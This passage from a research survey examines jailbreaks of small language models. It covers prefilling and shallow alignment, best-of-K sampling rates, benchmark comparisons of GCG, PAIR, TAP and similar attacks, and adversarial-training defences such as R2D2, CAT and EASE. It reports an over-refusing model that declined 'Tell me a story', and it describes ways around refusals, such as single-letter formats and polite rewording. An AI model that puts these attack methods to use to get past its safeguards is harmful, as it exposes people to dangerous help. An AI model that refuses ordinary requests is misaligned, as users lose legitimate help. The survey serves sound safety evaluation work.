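Later work still finds that researchers can switch refusal on and off from inside the model, but challenges the idea that a single direction controls it. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds distinct directions for them. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble a model's statement that it lacks an ability or needs more information. Yet steering a model along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study's explanation is that the kinds of refusal share a core, with additional features that shape their style.

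Recognising harm and refusing are partly separate, which is a more serious complication. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a different direction for each, and Chua and colleagues later used this distinction to compare jailbreaks.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) shows that a prefilled model can detect harm and still fail to refuse. In four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and in one with 14 billion, a simple classifier trained on the activations detected harm as clearly when prefilling had worked as when the model refused. Kwon then strengthened the signal for harm during different parts of the reply. Strengthening it throughout the first half restored refusal to 42%, about as much as strengthening it throughout the whole reply. Refusal reached only 6% when the signal was strengthened in the second half, even at double strength, and only 9% when it was strengthened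 at the very start. Refusal therefore depended on the early part of the reply, but on more than its first word or two. Kwon attributes the attack's success to the model's general tendency to continue the text it has been given, rather than to any specific suppression of safety.

The model's internal signal that an answer is harmful may even grow stronger as the answer gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. The model's activations separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly at these markers than at the surrounding words, and the separation improved deeper into the reply. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) finds that even when the GCG attack suppresses the final refusal signal, an earlier pattern of activity associated with refusing often persists. The study uses this pattern to detect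 jailbreaks.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, question whether one explanation can cover all jailbreaks. Their method, LOCA, starts from a successful jailbreak and the plain request behind it. It copies parts of the model's internal state from the plain request into the jailbreak, one feature of one token at a time. At each step it picks the change that should bring the model's next-token prediction closest to the original refusal, and it stops when the model's first token matches the first token of that refusal.

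On Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes on average were enough to restore refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed after 20. The changes differed from case to case. For one AutoDAN prompt about illegal firearms, two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless programming questions. The jailbreak therefore seems to have made the request look less harmful and more like ordinary work.

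These interpretations are tentative. When Kumar and Ahuja repeated the analysis in an earlier layer, five changes restored refusal, but the last one strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which they couldn't explain. Their main measure also uses only the first token of a reply to decide whether refusal was restored, so a reply that opened with a refusal and then complied would count as a refusal. The work on shallow alignment gives good reason not to rely on the opening alone.

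### Which attacks the explanation covers

Shallow alignment best explains attacks that control how the reply begins, such as prefilling, prefix injection, refusal suppression and GCG. Repeated sampling makes it more likely that at least one reply will happen to begin without a refusal.

The reliance of refusals on their first few words also matters for some prompts that nobody designed as attacks. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused. Telling the model to answer with a single letter cut the probability of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. The instruction leaves no room for the words that normally open a refusal. A safety test in this format could therefore make a model look more compliant than it is in conversation.

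Translation is harder to explain this way. When a question about a neighbour's messages is asked in a language with little safety training data, the model can still begin its reply with a refusal. Shallow alignment explains why a model that starts to answer doesn't stop, but mismatched generalisation is still needed to explain why it started. The same probably applies to requests disguised as computer code.

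Fictional framing is an intermediate case. A film scene opens with a setting or a line of dialogue, so the format takes the place of the usual refusal, much as the single letter does. But the model could still decline to write the scene, and a story may also make the request seem harmless.

Recovery training might still help against translated or fictional requests, because a model that fails to detect harm in the request may detect it in its own answer. All 256 recovery examples began with harmful instructions that were not disguised in these ways. Qi and colleagues tested the retrained Llama 2 only against fine-tuning and the attacks in their table, so it is unknown whether the model would stop partway through writing a harmful film scene.

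## Llama 2 7B Chat asked the same question many times

Qi and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B Chat by sending the same harmful request many times under different sampling settings. Huang, Gupta and colleagues had introduced this attack, which they called generation exploitation, in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). On the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG.

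*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined how Huang and colleagues had obtained the two figures, and found that the attack that varied sampling settings had 392 attempts at each request, while the attack that optimised a suffix against the model's own gradients had one. Without that difference, it would be surprising if a few sampling settings did more than an optimised suffix.

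### One answer against 392

A language model scores every candidate for the next token, and the sampling settings determine how it chooses among them. At temperature T, the probability of a candidate with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose the reply to the question about a neighbour's messages can begin with only two words, and the one that opens a refusal scores 5 points higher than the one that opens a list of software. The model then starts the list 0.67% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 7.6% of the time at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the word with the higher score, which is called greedy decoding. The top-k and top-p settings restrict the choice to the most probable tokens.

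Huang and colleagues drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and a classifier then labelled it a success or a failure. For GCG, they optimised a suffix for 500 steps, kept the sampling settings fixed and drew one answer to the final prompt.

The 89% is therefore a best-of-392 rate and the 31% a one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two rates to judging one treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. They suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 chances, counting a request as a success if any of 392 prompts from its 500 steps worked. The current figures don't show which attack is stronger.

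### How small probabilities add up

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request with probability p each time someone asks. It fails to do so with probability 1 − p. If the answers are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a probability p of 0.01 of succeeding, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds 98% of the time. In the earlier worked example, a harmful answer still had a probability of about 0.0067 after preference training. At that value, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 49% of the time. For small p, an even chance of at least one success takes roughly 0.69/p attempts, or 69 when p is 0.01.

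The formula also shows that a single refusal proves little. A model that answered harmfully half the time would refuse the first request half the time. Even 100 refusals in a row don't rule out a p of 3%, since a model with that p would produce such a run about one time in twenty.

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when each one starts a new conversation with the same prompt and settings. The assumption fails if earlier refusals stay in the conversation, because the model is then replying to a different text, and it fails for attacks such as PAIR, which use each refusal to write the next prompt. Broadwater (2026) treats independence as an approximation and notes that shared server conditions could make answers resemble one another (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*).

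### Requests with different chances

A model doesn't have one p for all harmful requests. It may refuse to help with a bomb practically every time and waver over a song lyric. For n requests, the best-of-K rate is

(1/n) · Σ [ 1 − (1 − p_i)^K ],

and putting the average p into the simple formula overstates it. Take 100 requests with an average p of 20%. If each has a p of exactly 20%, practically all of them succeed within 49 attempts. If 20 always succeed and 80 never do, the rate stays at 20% however often anyone asks.

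This difference explains the main experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. They took the 100 requests that Huang and colleagues had used and sampled 49 answers to each under each of the 49 settings, then also tested temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, so the average barely changed but fewer requests were almost certain to fail every time. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

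These results partly contradict the claim by Huang and colleagues that certain settings make a model more vulnerable. The settings hardly matter to someone who gets only one answer from the 13B model, but random settings help a good deal if that person gets 49.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect in data from attacks on several models with 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, it usually shrank much more slowly, because a few requests with a tiny p still failed after thousands of attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, leaving no very hard requests to slow the average's decline.

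A tester who can make only 100 attempts per request can estimate each p from those attempts and use the formula to predict the best-of-1,000 rate. This prediction can be too low, because a request that never succeeded in the 100 attempts gets a p of zero and is predicted never to succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the error on Llama 3.1 8B with an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalisation. The method predicted a best-of-1,000 rate of 81%, but the true rate was 98%.

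Feng and colleagues came within about one percentage point by assuming that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If ASR_n is the best-of-n rate, the share of requests still unanswered after N attempts is then about

1 − ASR_N ≈ (1 − ASR_n) · (n/N)^α,

where α describes how the values of p are spread near zero. Suppose 20% of requests hold out for 100 attempts and α is 0.5. After 1,000 attempts, about 6% still hold out. If all the requests had the same p, the share would be one in ten million.

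Random letter changes also work on Llama 2 7B. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), they succeeded on 91.4% of requests within 1,200 attempts each and 98.0% within 3,600, with no further rise by 7,200. After the paper's proposed defensive training, they succeeded on only 14.0% of requests within 7,200 attempts. Training can thus make p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so small for most requests that even thousands of attempts rarely succeed.

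### Plain questions against the best published attack

If repetition alone is this effective, a new attack should have to beat it. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had compared 17 attacks on eight models with 160 questions. Its baseline was to ask each plain question once, while most of the attacks had up to about 50 attempts per question.

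Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of the same questions 50 times, verbatim, at a temperature of 2.0. The table shows their result beside those of Chu and colleagues for the same model. The strongest attack, LAA, puts the question into a ready-made jailbreak template and searches at random for a suffix that works.

| Method | Success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat | Judge |
|---|---|---|
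| Plain question, one answer | 31% | GPT-4 |
| PAIR | 48% | GPT-4 |
| GCG | 56% | GPT-4 |
| AutoDAN | 58% | GPT-4 |
| Generation exploitation, 50 answers | 72% | GPT-4 |
| Plain question, 50 answers at temperature 2.0 | 83% | Fine-tuned classifier |
| LAA | 88% | GPT-4 |

The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, mainly because different judges scored the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier from the generation exploitation study, while Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 with three criteria that an answer had to meet. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most answers, but they may agree less at a temperature of 2.0, where a model often produces garbled text that a lenient judge may accept. The attempts also differed, because Chu and colleagues took only the most probable answer to each candidate prompt. LAA's successes therefore come from varying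 the prompt, not from sampling.

The 72% for generation exploitation is better evidence because it was measured with the same questions and judge as LAA's 88%. The attack also uses only plain questions. On Llama 2 7B Chat, changing the sampling settings and asking 50 times succeeded more often than every other attack except LAA.

Repeated sampling is a strong baseline for Llama 2, but it gained much less on newer models. Chu and colleagues found that it raised the rate from 39% to 50% on Llama 3 8B and from 39% to 44% on Llama 3.1 8B. LAA reached 88% and 55% on the same two models.

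All of these rates are inflated because answering some of the questions isn't necessarily a failure. One question asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten questions on political activities and found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not. Such questions probably account for much of the 31% baseline.

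### A hundred answers at an ordinary temperature

A temperature of 2.0 is unusual in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea at 0.8, the default in Ollama. They also used more plainly harmful requests, 50 from AdvBench with near-duplicates removed, and gave each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times.

When the model answered each of the 50 requests once, no answer counted as a success under any of the three judges. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier from the generation exploitation study, and 50% by the strictest judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring guide. Judges often disagree this much, even on identical answers. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%.

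The keyword result shows only that every request got at least one answer without a stock refusal phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated answers, just as a model's do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 answers each, even if every answer had failed. Measuring a best-of-K rate therefore requires a more accurate judge than measuring a one-shot rate.

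The 50% figure could also be too low. Nguyen and colleagues write that a scoring model selected the best of the 100 answers. If the Qwen judge rated only that answer, it may have missed a more harmful one. The team ran the test once and didn't check the Qwen judge against independent human labels. But the rate was far above zero under both the strictest judge and the informal reading, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

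If all 50 requests had the same p, a best-of-100 rate of 50% would imply a p of about 0.7%. A tester who drew one answer per request would then report a success rate of 0% about seven times in ten. The requests surely differ, so 0.7% isn't an estimate for any one of them, but the calculation shows how a model can pass a test that draws one answer per request and still be jailbroken on half the requests when each is tried 100 times.

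### Newer models and the value of one answer

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) checked whether newer small models also change their answers. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered 876 plain harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A judge marked each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

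Some of this variation is less alarming than it sounds. Counting partial help as refusal reduces the average share of requests whose verdict changed from 24.9% to 11.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the least stable requests were for copyrighted text. The judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on identical answers from Qwen 2.5.

A single answer predicts a model's usual response to a request fairly well. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority verdict on the request 92.5% of the time. But it is a poor predictor of whether the model will comply at least once when asked repeatedly. Larsen found full compliance in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, and in half of those, an attacker could expect to need about two attempts or fewer.

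### When more attempts reverse a ranking

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B, a chat model trained on ShareGPT conversations. DeepInception places the request inside several layers of a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack has the target model rephrase the request until the model no longer refuses it.

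| Attack on Vicuna 7B | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% (one answer) | 66% (five answers) |
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches, up to five rounds each) | 16% (one search, up to five rounds) |

When each attack got at most five answers, DeepInception went from trailing the rewriting attack by 32 percentage points to leading it by 50. The number of answers isn't the only cause, because the rewriting attack also lost four of its five starting points, and each of its revisions depends on the one before. DeepInception's prompt stayed the same, so its rise is easier to interpret. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would succeed at least once 85% of the time. The observed rate of 66% suggests that, as with Llama 2, the chance of success per attempt differs widely between requests.

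Feng and colleagues saw the ranking of two attacks reverse without any such change in method. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, random letter changes did worse than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes when each had one attempt, but better from 15 attempts onwards. An attack that often succeeds on a few requests can lead at first, then fall behind one that has a small chance of succeeding on nearly all of them.

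### Which rate fits which threat

To estimate how many harmful answers its chatbot will give ordinary users, a company needs the one-shot rate, measured at the settings the chatbot uses. Broadwater multiplies that rate by the number of requests, which gives the expected number of harmful answers whether or not the answers are independent. In his test, two models answered 90 risky prompts 100 times each at a temperature of zero. Google's Gemma 3N E4B gave a harmful answer 5.4% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 1.3%, or about 5,400 and 1,300 harmful answers per 100,000 prompts of this kind. Most users send far fewer such prompts, so the company also needs to know how common they are.

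The best-of-K rate is the relevant measure when one person is determined to get one harmful answer. K should be the number of attempts the person can make before the service blocks the account or the cost becomes too high. Testers rarely know that number, so a curve showing the rate at several values of K is more useful than a single figure. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such a curve.

The attacker also has to find the successful answer among the K answers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the rate fell only modestly when a separate scoring model, rather than the judge, chose the answer, so recognising compliance adds little difficulty. Recognising whether the instructions are correct may be much harder for someone who needed to ask for them.

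A persistent attacker can vary the method as well as repeat it. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR against Mistral 7B in nine configurations, combining three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. An attacker who picked a configuration at random would have succeeded on an average of 39.7% of the 100 requests, and one who knew the best configuration would have succeeded on 69%. An attacker who tried all three templates, with three rounds of rewriting each, would have succeeded at least once on 88%.

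To compare two attacks, researchers need to collect the same number of answers from the target for each. They also need to show, as Chouldechova and colleagues propose, that both attacks work better than sending the plain request that many times. The effort involved can still differ, since GCG needs hours of computation and resending a question needs almost none.

The company running a model can also make repetition less useful by lowering the temperature. Larsen found that the verdict changed among five answers to the same request for 5% to 12% of requests at a temperature of zero, and for 13% to 24% at 1.0. Some variation remains at zero because graphics cards don't always round numbers the same way. But lowering the temperature mainly works against attackers who send the same text each time. Someone who randomly changes a few capital letters sends a new prompt on every attempt, and the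 model may then answer differently even at a temperature of zero.

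## Zephyr 7B with and without adversarial training

Making each jailbreak attempt less likely to succeed usually takes further training. In a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model against GCG, an automated attack that kept adapting to the model during training. GCG succeeded 5.5% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 69.5% against Zephyr 7B, a closely related model without such training. R2D2 helped much less against attacks that reword the request.

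### A model trained only to be helpful

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues built Zephyr 7B from the Mistral 7B base model (*Zephyr*, 2023). They trained it first with SFT on about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four replies each. GPT-4 had scored the replies for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

Zephyr and Starling therefore had much the same origins in a Mistral base model and GPT-4's preferences, but Zephyr's developers did not claim that it was harmless. They say they did not consider whether it produces harmful outputs or illegal advice, partly because suitable synthetic data is harder to prepare. On HarmBench, Zephyr complied with 83% of the standard requests when asked directly.

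### Training against a moving attack

Earlier researchers had trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. At 20 minutes per prompt, however, GCG is too slow to attack the current model from scratch at every step. R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and improving a few of them at each step. Each prompt comes with a target, the opening of a harmful answer. Training repeats these steps:

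1. Draw eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, using the model's current weights, and keep the improved versions.
3. Update the model's weights to make the targets less likely and a refusal more likely.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

The loss in the third step is

−log( 1 − π(t|x) ) − log π(t_refusal|x) + L_SFT.

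Here x is the attack prompt, t is its target and t_refusal is a fixed refusal. For the question about a neighbour's messages, t might be the first words of a list of software. The first term is 2.3 when the model gives those words a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. The second term falls as the refusal becomes more likely. A model could minimise both terms by refusing everything, so the third term continues ordinary SFT on the conversations used for Zephyr.

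The whole R2D2 run had 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards, or 128 card-hours. Building 4,000 attack prompts from scratch, eight for each update, would have taken more than 1,300 card-hours. Even so, R2D2 used a lot of computing time for a small model. Tunstall and colleagues' training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 such cards, or 32 to 64 card-hours.

### Results by attack

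The next table separates HarmBench's 200 standard requests from the 100 contextual ones, which come with background passages. In the few-shot attack, a language model writes new prompts modelled on earlier attempts.

| Attack success rate (%) | Zephyr, standard | R2D2, standard | Zephyr, contextual | R2D2, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 83.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 48.0 |
| GCG | 90.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 21.0 |
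| AutoDAN | 97.5 | 10.5 | 96.0 | 43.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 83.4 | 5.2 | 88.7 | 36.2 |
| Persuasion | 31.1 | 20.7 | 60.0 | 44.2 |
| Few-shot | 77.0 | 47.0 | 80.0 | 69.0 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| TAP | 83.0 | 76.5 | 91.0 | 78.0 |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely on the standard requests. It also made AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks far less successful, although training had included neither. Little of this protection carried over to PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are fluent prose.

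TAP did no better than a plain request on Zephyr, since both succeeded 83% of the time. On the R2D2 model, a plain request succeeded 1% of the time and TAP 76.5%. Rewording a request could therefore usually get around the safeguard that R2D2 training had added. A tester who tried only plain requests and GCG would have found the model almost perfectly safe on this set.

The R2D2 model complied with 48% of the contextual requests when asked directly, without any jailbreak. Perhaps it had learned to recognise short harmful commands but not the same kind of intent in longer material.

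Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several different attacks. The results for Llama 2 7B Chat, which people red-teamed by hand, partly support this. Across all 400 text requests, GCG succeeded more often on Llama than on the R2D2 model, but PAIR and TAP each succeeded on 9.3% of requests with Llama, compared with 48.0% and 60.8% with the R2D2 model. People probably tried a wider range of wordings on Llama than GCG can produce, although the two models also differ in other ways.

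### The other difference between the two models

Mazeika and colleagues started from the Mistral base model rather than the finished Zephyr, combined R2D2 with Zephyr's SFT stage and left out DPO. The two models in the table therefore differ in both adversarial training, which only the R2D2 model had, and DPO, which only the original Zephyr had.

This matters because DPO on scores for helpfulness may have made Zephyr more willing to comply. The SFT-only Mistral model that Su and colleagues tested gives a rough idea of the effect. It complied with 32% of direct requests, compared with about 66% for Zephyr and 14% for the R2D2 model over all 400 requests. GCG succeeded on 59% of requests with the SFT-only model. If that model approximates the R2D2 model without adversarial training, then adversarial training accounts for most of the drop in GCG's success between Zephyr and the R2D2 model, but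 only about a third of the drop in compliance with direct requests. The approximation is imperfect because the two models' SFT may have differed.

The missing DPO also makes it harder to tell how much R2D2 reduced the model's general ability. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr and 6.5 for Mistral's own 7-billion-parameter chat model. Mazeika and colleagues warn that the comparison with Zephyr is inexact. Tunstall and colleagues had found preference training critical to Zephyr's results, so some of the 1.3-point gap probably comes from the missing DPO rather than from R2D2. Running Zephyr's SFT stage with and without the attacks, then applying the same DPO to both models, would show how much R2D2 itself lowers the score.

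### Refusing to tell a story

MT-Bench also did not measure a serious side effect, the R2D2 model's failure to answer many harmless requests. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave the model 40 such requests, phrased as commands like the harmful ones in HarmBench, and it answered only 42.5% of them.

The model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely whether it could tell one. The same rewording also got it to answer a request about building a bomb. R2D2 had apparently trained it to refuse requests based on their grammatical form as well as harmful content. A model can refuse most requests in conversation and still do well on common knowledge tests such as MMLU, because testers usually run them without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply.

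An attacker can exploit the same narrowness. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, reasoned that R2D2 had taught the model to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by a suffix. They attacked with a different structure and reached a 100% success rate. Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks, even fifteen of them, can't rule out that an attack designed for that defence would succeed.

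### Cheaper training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with an attack that doesn't have to produce text. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Their attack shifts these numbers slightly in whatever direction makes a harmful answer ŷ more likely:

δ ← δ + α · sign( ∇ log π(ŷ | x + δ) ).

Here δ is the shift, α is the step size, and a limit ε keeps the shift small. Users could not type the shifted embeddings, because they no longer correspond to real words. But the attack follows the gradient directly instead of testing many possible token swaps, as GCG must. It needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the model for each prompt, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward for R2D2.

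The often-quoted 299-fold saving for the whole of training is probably too high. It is based on R2D2 running for 2,000 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 updates, the saving would be about 75-fold, which is still large.

The team proposed two versions, CAT and CAPO. CAT uses a loss similar to R2D2's, including the SFT term on ordinary conversations. CAPO uses a method related to DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer when its input has been shifted. The reference model sees the unshifted prompt. CAPO doesn't need ordinary conversations in its training data, because staying close to the reference model helps keep the model from refusing everything.

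On 40 HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with CAT. Its success rate against the R2D2 model is 40% in the paper's text but 60% in its results table. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on every request against Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, after CAPO, but PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B after CAT. Forty requests are too few to show that a success rate is close to zero.

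One of the team's experiments included a control that the R2D2 comparison lacks. They trained Google's Gemma 2B with CAPO but without the attacks, and the model became no more robust. The attacks were therefore necessary for the gain, at least in that model.

CAT lowered every model's scores on standard tests somewhat, slightly more than R2D2 did. Models trained with CAT or CAPO refused far fewer harmless commands than those trained with R2D2. But stronger CAPO settings could make Gemma very robust and practically useless, so a developer has to choose how much ability to give up.

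Xhonneux and colleagues describe latent adversarial training, which Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which perturbs the activations in a model's hidden layers. In some cases it helped models forget triggers planted by poisoned training data. Its attacks did not target a particular harmful answer, so that result is little evidence of how well it prevents jailbreaks. Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the same year, train a model to divert the activations that lead to harmful output, with the aim of stopping harmful answers whatever the prompt.

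### Reasoning only about suspicious prompts

*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses models small enough to run on a phone. It starts from deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. This reasoning can help the model recognise a disguised request, but it also slows down answers to harmless questions. EASE trains the model to reason only when a prompt resembles attacks that have worked on it before.

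In the first phase, a larger teacher model receives a harmful prompt and a written policy for that type of harm, then writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, removes harmful answers, and the small model trains on the rest without seeing the policy. The best teacher was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which did better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues suggest that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't follow overly complex reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter teacher did worse again because its safety reasoning was poor.

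In the second phase, the researchers tested the original small model on 10,000 disguised requests from the WildJailbreak dataset and selected 1,500 that succeeded. They trained the model to reason about these, and to respond immediately to 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones. The table shows success rates on WildJailbreak's separate test prompts. Refusal training used the same harmful prompts as EASE, but with only the final answers.

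| WildJailbreak success rate (%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 42.8 | 46.7 | 32.5 |
| Refusal training | 23.3 | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| Deliberative alignment | 11.7 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| EASE | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The paper's claim of "up to 17%" fewer successful attacks than refusal training is in percentage points. The largest difference, 17.7 points, was for Llama on harmful requests from real ChatGPT conversations. PAIR succeeded on at most 2% of a set of AdvBench requests after EASE training, compared with 36% to 42% before.

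The other main figure, a 90% reduction in overhead, comes from comparing EASE with deliberative alignment on easy questions. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the smallest model's answers averaged 31 tokens with EASE and 317 with deliberative alignment. On WildJailbreak the reduction was only 32% to 48%, because the model reasoned about roughly 80% of the prompts. That extra reasoning is a sensible use of computation, since most users rarely send such prompts.

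Some of EASE's advantage may come from how it was tested. WildJailbreak supplied the attacks for both training and testing, though not the same prompts. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, the smallest model did slightly worse with EASE than with deliberative alignment (3.5% against 2.2%). Llama Guard also filtered the training answers, picked out the successful attacks and judged the final results, so any harmful answers it tends to miss could have gone unnoticed at every stage. The reported tests don't include GCG or any attack designed to keep the model from starting to reason.

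EASE reduced general ability only slightly, with MMLU scores falling 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points from the original models. But Shi and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal. Their ordinary tasks were school-style questions, common-sense completions and mathematics, which don't resemble harmful requests. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story, which is a good reason to include such a test.

### A model that helps write its own attacks

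EASE selects its attacks once, before the final training phase. Self-MOA, from *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026), updates its attacks as the model changes, as R2D2 does, but uses fluent prompts instead of suffixes. It works on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

In each of 15 rounds, one attacker model expands 1,000 harmful prompts and another rewrites them to hide their intent. The target model answers each prompt several times, and automatic judges score the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attackers train on the prompts that produced a harmful and useful answer. Pairs of better and worse answers become preference data for the target. After about every 1,000 pairs, the target trains on them with a version of DPO that gives safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness a weight of 0.01.

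To test whether automatic feedback alone could teach a model to be safe, the researchers first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on about 15,600 harmful questions with answers. Self-MOA then raised the average safety score on six sets of harmful prompts by 41.2% over the stripped models. The score was also 17.1% higher than after training on about 70,000 comparisons from a human-supervised dataset, although Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data. When people rated the answers, this advantage was smaller, at 7.9%.

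These percentages describe changes in an average score, so they can't be compared with attack success rates. Most of the six sets consist of plain harmful requests. A larger benchmark, SALAD-Bench, includes 5,000 disguised ones, but the reported 35.0% improvement averages them with other prompts. The results therefore show that very small models can regain safe behaviour without human labels, but they are weaker evidence that such models resist jailbreaks.

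These results also don't show what the method would add to a normal release. Saha and colleagues caution that performance may differ if training starts from a model that already has safety training. By their measure, helpfulness on safe prompts fell modestly, by 4.1% from the stripped models, compared with 4.8% for the human-supervised dataset. An automatic scorer produced these figures, so they aren't a direct count of refusals of harmless requests.

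### Whether small models need this training

A developer has several reasons to skip adversarial training. Xu and colleagues point out that defences based on fine-tuning have to be repeated for each model and require computing power, expertise and good data. The protection may fail against a new attack, as R2D2's did. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove it with a little fine-tuning. A small model may also know too little to give much dangerous help, and refusing harmless requests could then do more damage than the occasional jailbreak.

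The objection that adversarial training takes too much computation has become weaker. Training on shifted embeddings takes far less computation than R2D2, and EASE used about 4,250 examples in its second phase. Xu and colleagues also note that such training adds very little overhead once the model is in use. The main alternative is a separate filter, which has to run alongside the model. One such filter, Llama Guard 3, has 8 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the smallest model that Shi and colleagues trained, so it would be impractical on many phones.

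A company whose users can only type messages has little reason to worry that the weights are easy to alter. Even partial protection could be worthwhile for that company if it makes successful attacks rarer or makes them take more work.

Over-refusal is the more serious objection, because it affects every user. The evidence suggests that narrow training data caused much of the over-refusal in R2D2, and that a developer can reduce it. But the newer methods have not been tested in a way that would show whether they avoid the problem. Until they are, a developer could reasonably start with ordinary refusal training. Even that would have considerably improved Zephyr, which answered 83% of HarmBench's standard requests when asked directly.

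## Sixty-three small models compared

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 chat models with up to 5 billion parameters in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, and 22 of them complied with more than half of a set of direct harmful requests. An earlier version of the study, from March 2025, covered 63 models from 15 families.

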